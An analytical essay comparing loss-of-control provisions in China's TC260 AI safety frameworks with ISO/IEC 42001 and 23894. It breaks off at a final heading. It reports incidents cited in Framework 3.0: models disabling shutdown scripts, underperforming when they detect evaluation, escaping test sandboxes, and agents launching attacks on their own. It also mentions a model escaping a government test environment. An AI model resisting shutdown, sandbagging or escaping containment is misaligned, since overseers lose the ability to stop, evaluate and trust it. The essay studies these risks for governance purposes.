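# Loss-of-control limits in China's state-directed AI standards and in ISO/IEC consensus standards

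## The two kinds of standards body and the four steps from naming a risk to binding a developer

Technical standards for artificial intelligence set out how organisations should build, test and manage AI systems. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes such standards, has published three AI safety frameworks since 2024, and all three raise the possibility that AI could escape human control. The newest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international AI standard, has no such principle. ISO and IEC, two Geneva-based organisations that publish standards for almost every industry, issued it in December 2023 as a general guide to managing AI inside an organisation.

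The reason for this gap may be political. A committee that works under a state regulator can include a catastrophic risk in its text because the regulator wants it there, while an international committee needs the support of dozens of countries. The documents also differ in age and purpose, and either difference could explain the gap just as well. Whatever the reason, a document can describe the danger of runaway AI without containing any test that a developer could fail.

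### The international committee

A technical standard is a written rule or method that many organisations follow so that their products or practices match. Standards set the thickness of a bank card and the test a bicycle helmet has to pass. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes international standards as documents that a recognised body approves after a consensus-building process and then reviews, every five years for ISO and every three to twelve for IEC. Consensus here requires general agreement, though not unanimity, and no sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of those concerned.

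A joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), develops their AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). National bodies nominate experts from companies and academia to take part, but only the national bodies vote.

More than 100 Chinese experts take part in SC 42, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China. They convene two of its working groups and have led the writing of six published documents, including ISO/IEC TS 8200, which deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. China's mirror committee for SC 42 is separate from TC260. China therefore helps write both kinds of document, so it is too simple to say that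 China worries about loss of control and the other countries don't.

### TC260 and the two agencies above it

Formally, TC260 is one of several hundred similar committees that SAC has approved, each of which plans, drafts and reviews standards in its own field. ANSI's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016) lists 536 of them in 2015. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members, *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, gives a minimum of 25 members per committee, who are supposed to represent producers, users, consumers and the public interest. TC260 dates from April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, an entry under its earlier name in a database from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

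A second agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), matters more in practice. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places TC260 under the CAC and describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. A CAC vice minister had already presided over the first meeting of the committee's second term in the mid-2010s, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a note from USITO, a trade association of American technology companies. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 had worked on Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, and named one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters.

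Officials do not write every line themselves. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of the 2025 framework, alongside universities and research laboratories. "State-directed" is still a fair label because the regulator steers the work. SESEC's *Recent Chinas Standardization Development* (2026) calls Chinese standardisation a strongly government-controlled system, even after a 2017 law introduced some market elements.

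### What each kind of document obliges anyone to do

International standards are not binding by themselves, so a company that ignores ISO/IEC 42001 breaks no law. A standard becomes binding when a legislature cites it in a law or a customer writes it into a contract.

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows its grade. GB, short for *guobiao* ("national standard"), marks a mandatory standard, and Chinese law forbids the sale of products and services that don't meet it. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies adopt by choice, though regulation can give it weight. For example, SESEC's report on the standards week describes three GB/T standards on large AI models, written to support existing rules on generative AI and synthetic media. GB/Z marks a guidance document. Experts at the same meeting said that GB/Z documents on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves)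 might later become recommended standards or, where justified, mandatory ones.

Technical documents rank below all of these. A standards committee issues them without making them national standards, and they bind no one. TC260 calls its practice guides "standards-related technical documents", for instance in its *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI. The three AI safety frameworks are also technical documents. They have no GB number of any grade, and Sheehan and Singer say that the 2025 version is not a binding regulatory document.

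So neither half of the opening pair binds a developer, but binding rules may follow one sooner than the other. Sheehan and Singer compare the 2025 framework with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, but they expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster. They cite the fact that TC260 took four months to follow its first framework with a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Labelling is a very different subject from loss of control, though, so this is little evidence that rules on loss of control would follow as quickly.

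### Loss of control, red lines and measurable limits

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Other writers define the term more broadly or narrowly. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the subject for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and arrived at a spectrum of three bands, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes limited harm or inconvenience. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

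Real incidents so far fall at the mild end of Apollo's scale. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026, which would be a deviation on that scale. The same article summarises the scenario in TC260's first framework, which would fall much nearer the severe end because a future AI obtains resources, replicates itself and competes with humans for control.

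*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the Chinese word *shikong* (失控) for AI in Chinese writing and separated two senses. The first is that a machine stops working according to its rules or to people's wishes, and the second is that people lose the ability to manage the machine. A factory robot that swings its arm wildly is out of control in the first sense even if a worker can still unplug it. Framework 3.0 uses the word once for a single unit going wrong in a fleet of robots and once in the principle about keeping AI under human control, so counting how often it appears would prove very little.

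A red line is a behaviour, capability or outcome that a document rules out. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing. At the Seoul summit that May, AI companies promised governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk. A public appeal during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 called for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A close Chinese counterpart is the "bottom line". China Daily quotes a Shanghai researcher as saying that the 2025 framework guards the bottom line of humanity's long-term survival, among other things.

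A measurable limit is a red line that can be checked with a test or a count. For example, "No AI system may copy itself without permission" is a red line. To make it measurable, someone would have to specify a test, the number of trials, and the number of successful copies at which a model fails.

### The four steps

Codifying an AI risk can take four steps: naming the risk, drawing a red line, making the line measurable and making it binding. Speed limits can develop in the same way. A government names speeding as a danger, forbids driving too fast, defines "too fast" as, say, more than 50 kilometres an hour in towns, and then makes that limit binding with police and fines. A document on AI risk may stop at any of these steps.

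A limit can also be binding without specifying a number. In December 1995, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit for cars with a requirement to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Three years later, the state's Supreme Court struck the rule down as too vague because drivers could not know in advance what it forbade. A mandatory AI standard that forbade "loss of control" without further detail would invite the same complaint.

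An official text that names a risk or draws a red line without setting a measurable limit is a declaration. China's first framework fits this definition, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also called it a declaration. Other governments write declarations too. Nine heads of state and government and the chiefs of nine AI companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but China did not. The signatories name loss of control and promise common technical standards, but they give no figure to test against.

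### The main documents in order of date

- February 2023: ISO/IEC 23894, international guidance on managing the risks of AI.
- December 2023: ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI.
- 9 September 2024: TC260's Framework 1.0, available in English in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).
- January 2025: TC260's draft plan of the standards needed to carry out Framework 1.0.
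- 15 September 2025: TC260's Framework 2.0, which added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.
- 22 September 2025: TC260's practice guide on emergency response, which the newsletter AI Safety in China describes as a scheme for classifying and grading AI security incidents and responding to them.
- October 2025: GB/T 46347, a recommended Chinese standard on assessing how well organisations manage AI risk.
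- May 2026: guidelines on AI agents from the CAC and other agencies, with "operational loss of control" among the listed risks, as The Straits Times reports.
- 14 September 2026: TC260's Framework 3.0.

### Five explanations for the gap

The voting rule is one possible explanation. If SC 42 needs consensus, a determined minority might be able to keep a catastrophic risk out of the text. That would leave evidence that someone proposed a limit and others opposed it.

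Perhaps nobody proposed a loss-of-control limit. Committees work on what their members bring to them, so a topic that no national body proposes never reaches a vote. The published standard would look the same whether a limit was never proposed or was proposed and blocked by the voting rule, so the text alone does not show which happened.

The kind of document may matter more than either. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it prescribes how an organisation runs its processes and lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A fixed limit on a particular danger would not belong in it, whoever controlled the vote. If so, similar Chinese standards should also lack such limits. GB/T 46347 is a reasonable one to check, because its description of the risk management process comes from ISO/IEC 23894.

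Age may also explain why older international standards do not name loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI risk management standards were written for the systems that preceded general-purpose AI, and that their publishers update them too slowly to keep pace. ISO/IEC 23894 came out about three months after the launch of ChatGPT. TC260 published its first framework nineteen months after that and has issued a new version every September since. If age is the reason, newer international documents should name the danger. SC 42 is developing a technical specification on the risks of generative AI (ISO/IEC TS 25568), and China is leading the work.

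The remaining possible explanation is that loss-of-control risk is hard to measure. Sheehan and Singer call the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature, in China and everywhere else. Apollo Research thinks that an approach based on model capabilities is not yet mature enough for systematic governance, and recommends restricting where systems run and what they are permitted to do. In July 2026, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority. If nobody knows how to measure this risk, then TC260 should have no measurable limit either.

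More than one of these explanations can be true, partly because they bear on different steps. Difficulty of measurement could explain why a standard gives no number, but hardly why it doesn't name the risk, since naming loss of control requires no test. An early date could explain why a text from 2023 does not mention the risk, but not why a text from September 2026 mentions it without giving a number.

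## What TC260's three frameworks say about loss of control

TC260 has described AI escaping human control in three documents over two years. The basic scenario has barely changed, but TC260 has given it more prominence. In 2024 it came last in a long list of risks. In 2025 TC260 wrote a governing principle about it, and by 2026 the committee was reporting that real models had already done some of what the scenario describes, on a small scale. TC260 has made far less progress on how to tell whether a developer has gone too far.

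### Framework 1.0: last on the list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides the risks of AI into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. The risks of use fall into four classes: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. Loss of control is listed last in the ethical class, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. In a single sentence, TC260 warns that a future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

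Parts of that scenario would be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could give a model a funded account and see whether it rents extra servers, or count the copies it makes of itself outside the test machine. Self-awareness is harder to test because there is no accepted method. TC260 put all of these into the same sentence and offered no test for any of them.

TC260 classed loss of control as an ethical risk and wrote its technical countermeasures class by class, so the countermeasures for loss of control are the two it recommended for ethical risks. The first is that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which would not stop a model from copying itself. The second is that AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency controls, which might help if they still work on a system that is trying to get around them.

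The clearest call for human control comes near the end, in advice to users in key areas such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These users should supervise their AI systems, keep them under human authorisation and control, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. This puts the duty on the ministry or power company that uses an AI system, and much less clearly on the company that trained it.

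Of the ten guidelines for developers, the one closest to loss of control is mostly about bias, but it also calls for reliable alignment algorithms (methods for making a model behave as people intend) so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. Since loss of control officially counted as an ethical risk, the guideline may cover it, though a developer could easily read it as only about bias. Developers should also test their models regularly, for example in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. They set the objectives, scope and rules of these tests themselves, and the guidelines don't define a failing result.

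In one passage, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in specific industries, and requiring them to have safety protection throughout their life cycle. It did not give the threshold, though it could have given a figure for computing capacity even in 2024, since that is one of the few things about an AI system that can be counted. A figure would have clarified which systems need extra care, but the rule still would not have prohibited any behaviour.

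TC260 dealt with weapons more thoroughly, and its countermeasures match the risk. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It said developers should keep sensitive data from those fields out of training, remove features open to abuse, and trace what people use the systems for. The 2024 text already included both of the catastrophic risks that commentators later noticed in Framework 2.0.

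### Framework 2.0: a sudden leap and a fifth principle

TC260 justified its first revision by citing breakthroughs "beyond expectation", as Jiang reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). The examples were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and small but capable models that anyone could download.

TC260 added the same idea of surprise to its loss-of-control scenario. In the passage Jiang quotes, it wrote that nobody could rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness, seek external power and compete with humanity for control. Apart from the leaps, this list is almost the same as the one from 2024.

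The addition of the leap matters because it affects what sort of rule could work. If AI improves gradually, a regulator can test each new model and tighten the rules as the results get worse. A sudden jump could happen between two tests, and a limit based on the last results would then come too late. One could fairly naturally argue from this for precaution, but also that no one can know in advance where to set the limit.

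Framework 2.0 also adds a third group of risks, which TC260 calls derivative, for effects on society as a whole. TC260 moved the ethical risks, which still include loss of control, into this group. The group also covers falling demand for labour and pressure on electricity, land and water supplies. These have little in common with a contest between humans and machines for control of the world, except that all of them would affect everybody.

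A bigger change in Framework 2.0 was a fifth governing principle, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. The four principles in Framework 1.0 covered balancing innovation and safety, reacting quickly to risks, combining technology with management, and international cooperation. Framework 2.0 also gained an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer note that human control comes first among them.

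TC260's frameworks recommend that humans keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, they also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when a monitored value crosses a set threshold, and "one-click control," which lets a person stop it with a single action.

A circuit breaker needs a defined trigger, and "extreme situations" is too vague to be one. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges had a circuit breaker that paused trading when the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. It worked so badly that the regulator suspended it within a week, but its triggers were clear. For an AI system, the trigger might be a specific number of unauthorised attempts to reach the internet, or a single attempt to copy the model's own files.

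One-click control depends on where the model runs. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Chinese developers release many open-weight models, meaning that they publish the models' internal parameters for others to download. In 2025, TC260 warned that flaws in such models could spread to products built on them and that criminals could retrain the models. It proposed a stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

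How strict it is to leave the final decision to a human depends largely on which stages count as "critical". If an agent makes 300 small purchases an hour, a person could approve each one, or only the monthly budget, and claim either way to have made the final decision.

### Two meanings of "loss of control" in the 2025 text

Framework 2.0 also contains the phrase "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This danger differs from runaway AI because people lose control of dangerous knowledge, and the AI may be doing what its user asked.

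As Jiang explains, developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while answering. TC260 feared that extremists could use these abilities to acquire know-how and eventually design, make and use weapons, undermining existing arms controls.

Its countermeasure was to exclude sensitive data from training, in much the same words as in 2024. That cannot be enough by itself, because a model that looks up documents when answering can use ones that were not in its training data. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the point that AI systems inevitably absorb some knowledge with both civilian and military uses. If that is right, filtering will always miss something.

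The weapons passage concerns misuse, but it is easy to mistake for evidence about runaway AI, especially when quoted without context. It is also easier to write a limit for misuse than for runaway AI. For example, a test could measure how much a model improves a non-expert's performance on a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. No such test appears in the passages quoted by Jiang or by Sheehan and Singer.

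### Framework 3.0: behaviour that models have already shown

In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 wrote that AI was moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", as models became better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems. It also saw signs that AI was already accelerating itself, with models learning, optimising and improving themselves recursively. TC260 called for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

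The scenario's starting point has changed again, from a leap that nobody could rule out in 2025 to a process that TC260 in 2026 thinks has begun. Calling for attention and vigilance is a mild response. A firmer one would have specified a measure to watch, such as the share of a laboratory's research that AI does without human help, and a value at which the laboratory should stop and consult someone.

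Principle 1.5 covers trustworthy application and the prevention of loss of control. TC260 wants stronger action against prominent risks, such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for international consensus on governance. The stated aim is to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

The word "always" makes principle 1.5 broader than anything in Framework 1.0, where the similar sentence was advice to users in key areas. The principle is a red line because it rules out an outcome. But it does not settle whether a model that obeys 9,999 out of 10,000 stop commands is under human control, so a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith.

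The principle also covers everything from an agent that deletes the wrong folder to an AI that competes with humanity for power, so a single limit is unlikely to suit both extremes.

TC260 made another change deeper in the text, which may be the most significant of the three years. It now lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent risks of models. TC260 says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In 2024, TC260 included acquiring outside resources in a scenario about the future. Two years later, it listed this among the defects of existing technology, a few lines from hallucination (models making things up).

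A box beside this list gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming a model or a company:

- Some models that received a command to shut down kept working on their task, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models that detected an evaluation deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real external systems.

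The shutdown example bears directly on the 2025 countermeasures, because a shutdown script is roughly a software version of one-click control, and TC260 was now reporting that models had disabled one. TC260 concludes more generally that such behaviour could defeat safety constraints and allow models to avoid human intervention, and that it raises new problems for controlling, interrupting and properly evaluating AI.

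Interruption would be a good candidate for a measurable limit. A standard could require, say, 1,000 shutdown commands at random moments during long tasks, and fail any model that ignored or obstructed one of them. TC260 set no such test in the box or in the list of risks around it. The example of models that perform worse on purpose shows why a test might not settle the matter, since a model could obey during the evaluation and behave differently afterwards. This lends some support to the idea that difficulty of measurement keeps numbers out of these texts, but it can't be the full explanation, because a test would still catch models that don't hide their behaviour.

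Escape from human control also remains among the derivative risks, where TC260 says it might occur. The 2026 framework therefore treats it both as an extreme possibility for society and as a fault that engineers have already observed. The section on technical countermeasures for derivative risks is short. It begins on page 19 of the Chinese text, and the next chapter starts on page 20.

### Agents in Framework 3.0

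TC260 gives agents far more space and describes four kinds of risk specific to them. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or someone may steal its identity. Its planning may go wrong because it misunderstands a request or because an attacker redirects it towards a different goal. The tools it calls may contain malicious instructions. False or stolen entries may corrupt its memory.

Most of these are ordinary security problems that an organisation can address by restricting permissions or checking tools. TC260 comes closer to loss of control in a section on cyberattacks, where it describes an agent with a legitimate task that breaks the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. It says that in serious cases this could lead to large-scale cyber incidents without warning. In an accompanying box, TC260 says that advanced models have repeatedly completed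 simulated multi-step attacks and got past the restrictions of test environments.

The framework has a separate appendix for agents, titled "Agentic AI risk management framework". It fills nine of the Chinese version's roughly 48 pages, three times as many as the appendix on grading. Its title suggests that, like the international standards, it sets out procedures for managing risk more than fixed limits.

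Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis on agents in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that earlier technology mostly carried events from the physical world into the virtual one, whereas an agent's actions in a virtual space can now affect the physical world. This worry is narrower than the 2024 scenario. An agent could cancel the wrong shipment or open the wrong valve without being self-aware or wanting power.

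### How the five risk levels work

Framework 2.0 also introduced the nearest thing that TC260 has to a measuring scale. SESEC describes a scheme that grades the risk of an AI application by three factors:

1. The application scenario, meaning where people use the system and what could go wrong there.
2. The level of intelligence, or how capable the system is.
3. The scale of the application.

The assessor then assigns one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The level should determine how strict the safety measures are.

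The lowest and highest risks are easy to grade. A tool that recommends films to the customers of one cinema would presumably be low risk, and an agent in charge of a national power grid would be near the top. An agent that reschedules operations for a group of hospitals with 40,000 patients a year is harder to grade, because health care is a sensitive field, the agent is fairly capable and the scale is middling. One assessor might call the risk considerable and another might call it major, and both grades would be consistent with the scheme.

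Numerical thresholds could settle the disagreement, but SESEC's summary contains no number or test for any boundary between levels, and no rule for combining the three factors. A threshold might, for example, class any medical system with more than 10,000 patients as a major risk, or move an agent up a level if it exceeds its permissions in more than one trial out of 1,000. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic. They add that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it, and that ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 began recruiting organisations to write a formal grading standard.

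Scale would be the easiest factor to quantify, because companies already count their users, and intelligence would be the hardest. The 2026 box adds to the difficulty, since a model that hides its abilities in a test could be assigned too low a level.

The scheme also suits AI used in banks and hospitals better than a model that escapes before release. Two of its three factors, scenario and scale, describe an AI system in use, but some of the incidents in the 2026 box happened during tests. A model that breaks out of a laboratory may have no customers and no application scenario, so those two factors would give little reason to treat it as dangerous, even if it were the most capable model in the country.

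Framework 3.0 keeps the three factors. Its agile governance principle is to grade risks by scenario, intelligence, scale and other dimensions, then match measures to the grade, but it includes no figures. CCTV's account of the release also emphasises grading and practicality without giving figures.

Two officials from organisations that helped draft Framework 3.0 discussed testing in that account. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said compliance testing still needed work and China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described tests whose content and scope change as the technology develops, with companies assessing themselves, third parties checking the results and regulators making spot checks.

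Li's approach avoids relying on a fixed test, which would quickly become outdated, but it makes a stable limit less likely. If the test changes every few months, passing it may mean something different from one year to the next, and someone has to decide each time what counts as good enough. This gives the regulator a lot of discretion, which the CAC may well prefer to a numerical limit that would bind it too.

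### The line on catastrophic risk that TC260 left for later

In the introduction to its principles, TC260 calls for active research into "consensus-based guidelines" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The corresponding passage of Framework 1.0 has no such clause. TC260 thus acknowledges that such guidelines are needed and have yet to be written.

The wording is cautious. TC260 only asks people to study the guidelines, not to draft them, and guidelines are weaker than mandatory limits. They would also depend on consensus, though the sentence doesn't specify whose. It seems most likely to mean agreement among countries, since principle 1.5 refers to building international consensus and principle 1.4 to a global governance framework with broad support.

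If so, this complicates the contrast between state direction and consensus. The CAC did not need foreign governments to agree before it got a warning about runaway AI into TC260's text. But for the limit itself, TC260 is looking towards international agreement, which is slow to reach and might explain why international standards don't include one. The text fits two possible explanations. One is competition, since China would gain little from a strict limit on its own companies if American companies ignored it. The other, less flattering, is that calling for future consensus commits China to nothing now.

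The surrounding sentence gives equal weight to development and security, then names promoting AI innovation as the first task. Framework 1.0 did the same. But principle 1.1 now lists threats to human survival and development among the risks that call for timely action, and includes an instruction to hold firmly to the "safety bottom line". The 2024 version mentioned only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

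### How much the changes matter, according to outside readers

Chinese commentators welcomed the 2025 revision. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to ensuring that technology stays under human control. As Jiang notes, he was writing on the CAC's own website, where harsh criticism of a CAC project would be unlikely.

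Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, regarded the treatment of extreme risks as one of the most important updates in Framework 2.0. He wrote, in Sheehan and Singer's translation, that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations, and he mentioned weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour. This gives Framework 2.0 too much credit for naming these risks, because Framework 1.0 had named both a year earlier. Hong's claim is more defensible if he means that TC260 began to take them seriously, because a governing principle commits its drafters to more than the last entry in a list does.

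Geopolitechs described the revision as turning a declaration into an "operational manual", with more than thirty measures across an AI system's life cycle and technical steps such as kill switches. That seems fair for much of AI safety, although the contrast with 2024 is less sharp than Geopolitechs suggests. One of its examples, the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, was already in Framework 1.0. The description fits loss of control less well, because an operational manual would specify when to use a kill switch, and the phrase "extreme situations" leaves the operator to guess.

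Sheehan and Singer are more reserved, though they also see a significant evolution in the risks that TC260 covers. They doubt that loss of control will replace political content as the main concern of China's binding AI rules, and they note that the framework covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which ones the Communist Party prioritizes. They think China still gives more weight to development than to risk, in both words and actions. But they also think that detailed work on countermeasures may be giving substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

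Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 did publish an official English translation and refer to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But it released the text at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and the first framework had already led to domestic standards. Much of their assessment depends on this conclusion, because if TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners, the framework is diplomacy, and the passages on human survival may be there to make a good impression.

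China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that TC260 chose the same annual event for Framework 3.0, this time in Jinan. That fits their reading, but TC260 also calls for international consensus in several places in the new text, so the document may have two audiences.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* puts more emphasis on legal force. It observes that catastrophic risk has recently entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents but not binding regulation. It also cites research by Zou and colleagues, who found that a focus on content safety is common to China's binding AI rules. On this view, the frameworks reflect the worries of officials and their advisers rather than what the state is prepared to enforce.

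Wen told CCTV that Framework 3.0 isn't mandatory, but that a regulator can use it as a yardstick when dealing with a company, and that companies that follow it may earn customers' trust. This is plausible because the regulator that guides the framework also supervises the companies. A Chinese developer might well take a voluntary text from the CAC's standards committee more seriously than one from a foreign standards body.

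A regulator could ask a company whether it has a shutdown mechanism, but could not use principle 1.5 to decide whether the mechanism is reliable enough, because the principle sets no threshold for reliability. Wen does not seem to want a fixed threshold. He recommends a "dynamic balance" between safety and innovation, with stricter measures where the risk turns out to be higher, and rejects the search for a static point between the two. 华侨网 reports the presenter as saying in the same interview that Framework 3.0 sets out forbidden acts and draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. So TC260 is willing to forbid specific conduct that it can describe clearly.

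These readers disagree less than they seem to. None of them claims that the frameworks bind developers or cites a numerical limit on loss of control. Hong and Wang think it matters that official experts now treat the danger as a matter of principle. Sheehan and Singer care more about whether standards and regulations will follow, which no one can tell from the text of a framework.

### The three versions on the four steps

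All three versions name loss of control as a risk, but none is binding. Whether Framework 1.0 draws a red line is debatable, because its demand for human control is addressed to users in key areas and it has no general principle on the subject. The five levels of 2025 are a move towards measurement, but they don't set a measurable limit because they lack boundaries that someone can check.

| Version | Names the risk | Draws a red line | Makes it measurable | Makes it binding |
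|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Yes: a future AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | In part: users in key areas should keep AI under human control | No: registration above "a certain threshold", with no figure | No |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Yes: adds a sudden leap in intelligence | Yes, in general terms: a principle on preventing loss of control, with the final decision left to humans | No limit reported: five named risk levels, with no number or test in SESEC's summary | No |
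| 3.0, September 2026 | Yes: adds self-improving AI and models that resist shutdown or hide abilities | Yes, in general terms: AI must always remain under human control | No number or test in the principles or the passages on model behaviour; guidelines on catastrophic risk left for later | No |

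## What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 say, and what they leave to the organisation

An organisation can fully follow ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 and still decide for itself whether to consider loss of control. The phrase does not appear in the free samples of either standard, and the closest topics in their published lists are broad ones, such as "safety" and "level of automation".

ISO and IEC sell the full texts and make only samples public. The sample of 42001, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), ends at the start of the clause on impact assessment. The sample of 23894, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), ends partway through the framework clause. Its European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), has the same text and a longer sample, which reaches the clause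 on scope and context. Beyond these points, only clause titles, summaries, and mappings of the clauses to other documents are public. It is therefore certain that the main planning clauses of 42001 don't mention loss of control, but less certain that the annexes don't.

### How an organisation assesses AI risk under 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. The same 51 pages have to suit a laboratory that trains the world's most capable models and a dentist who uses AI to book appointments. In the planning clauses, ISO/IEC gave the organisation four tasks:

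1. It sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, considers what they would mean for itself, for individuals and for societies, and estimates their likelihood "where applicable". It then compares the results with its own criteria.
3. It chooses controls (measures that reduce or maintain a risk), checks them against the list in Annex A, and writes down why it included some and left out others. Designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
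4. It assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, but a note allows an organisation to use its own sector's definition instead. In safety engineering, for example, risk usually means the probability of harm combined with its severity.

A conscientious company could use these clauses to address loss of control, since an escaped AI would affect societies. But a company only has to assess the consequences of risks it has identified, and the clauses don't require it to look for this one. The closest passage is in the introduction, where ISO/IEC note that systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use and need special consideration. That fits a fraud detector that gradually starts blocking honest customers better than it fits a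 model that disables its own shutdown script.

### The annexes

Annex A of 42001 lists the controls, and Annex B, which takes up about half of the document, explains how to apply them. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk. The objectives range from accountability and transparency to having enough AI expertise (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

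More detail is public about the corresponding lists in 23894. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists eleven objectives, including safety, security, robustness, fairness, privacy and environmental impact. It also lists seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency, level of automation, machine learning, hardware problems, life-cycle problems and the readiness of the technology.

Level of automation comes closest to loss of control, because people have fewer chances to step in when a system does more by itself. But designers normally choose that level, for instance by deciding whether a bank employee must approve each loan. TC260's scenario is instead about an AI that takes more freedom than its designers gave it. Safety is a broad enough objective to include almost anything.

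ISO/IEC 23894 gives human oversight a minor role, mentioning it as one of the subjects on which people affected by automated decisions can give their views.

NIST mapped the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 to its AI Risk Management Framework, which has an item on phasing out AI systems safely. It matched this item to the guidance on "AI system operation and monitoring" in Annex B of 42001. A company could put an emergency shutdown procedure under that heading, along with many routine matters.

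### Guidance in 23894

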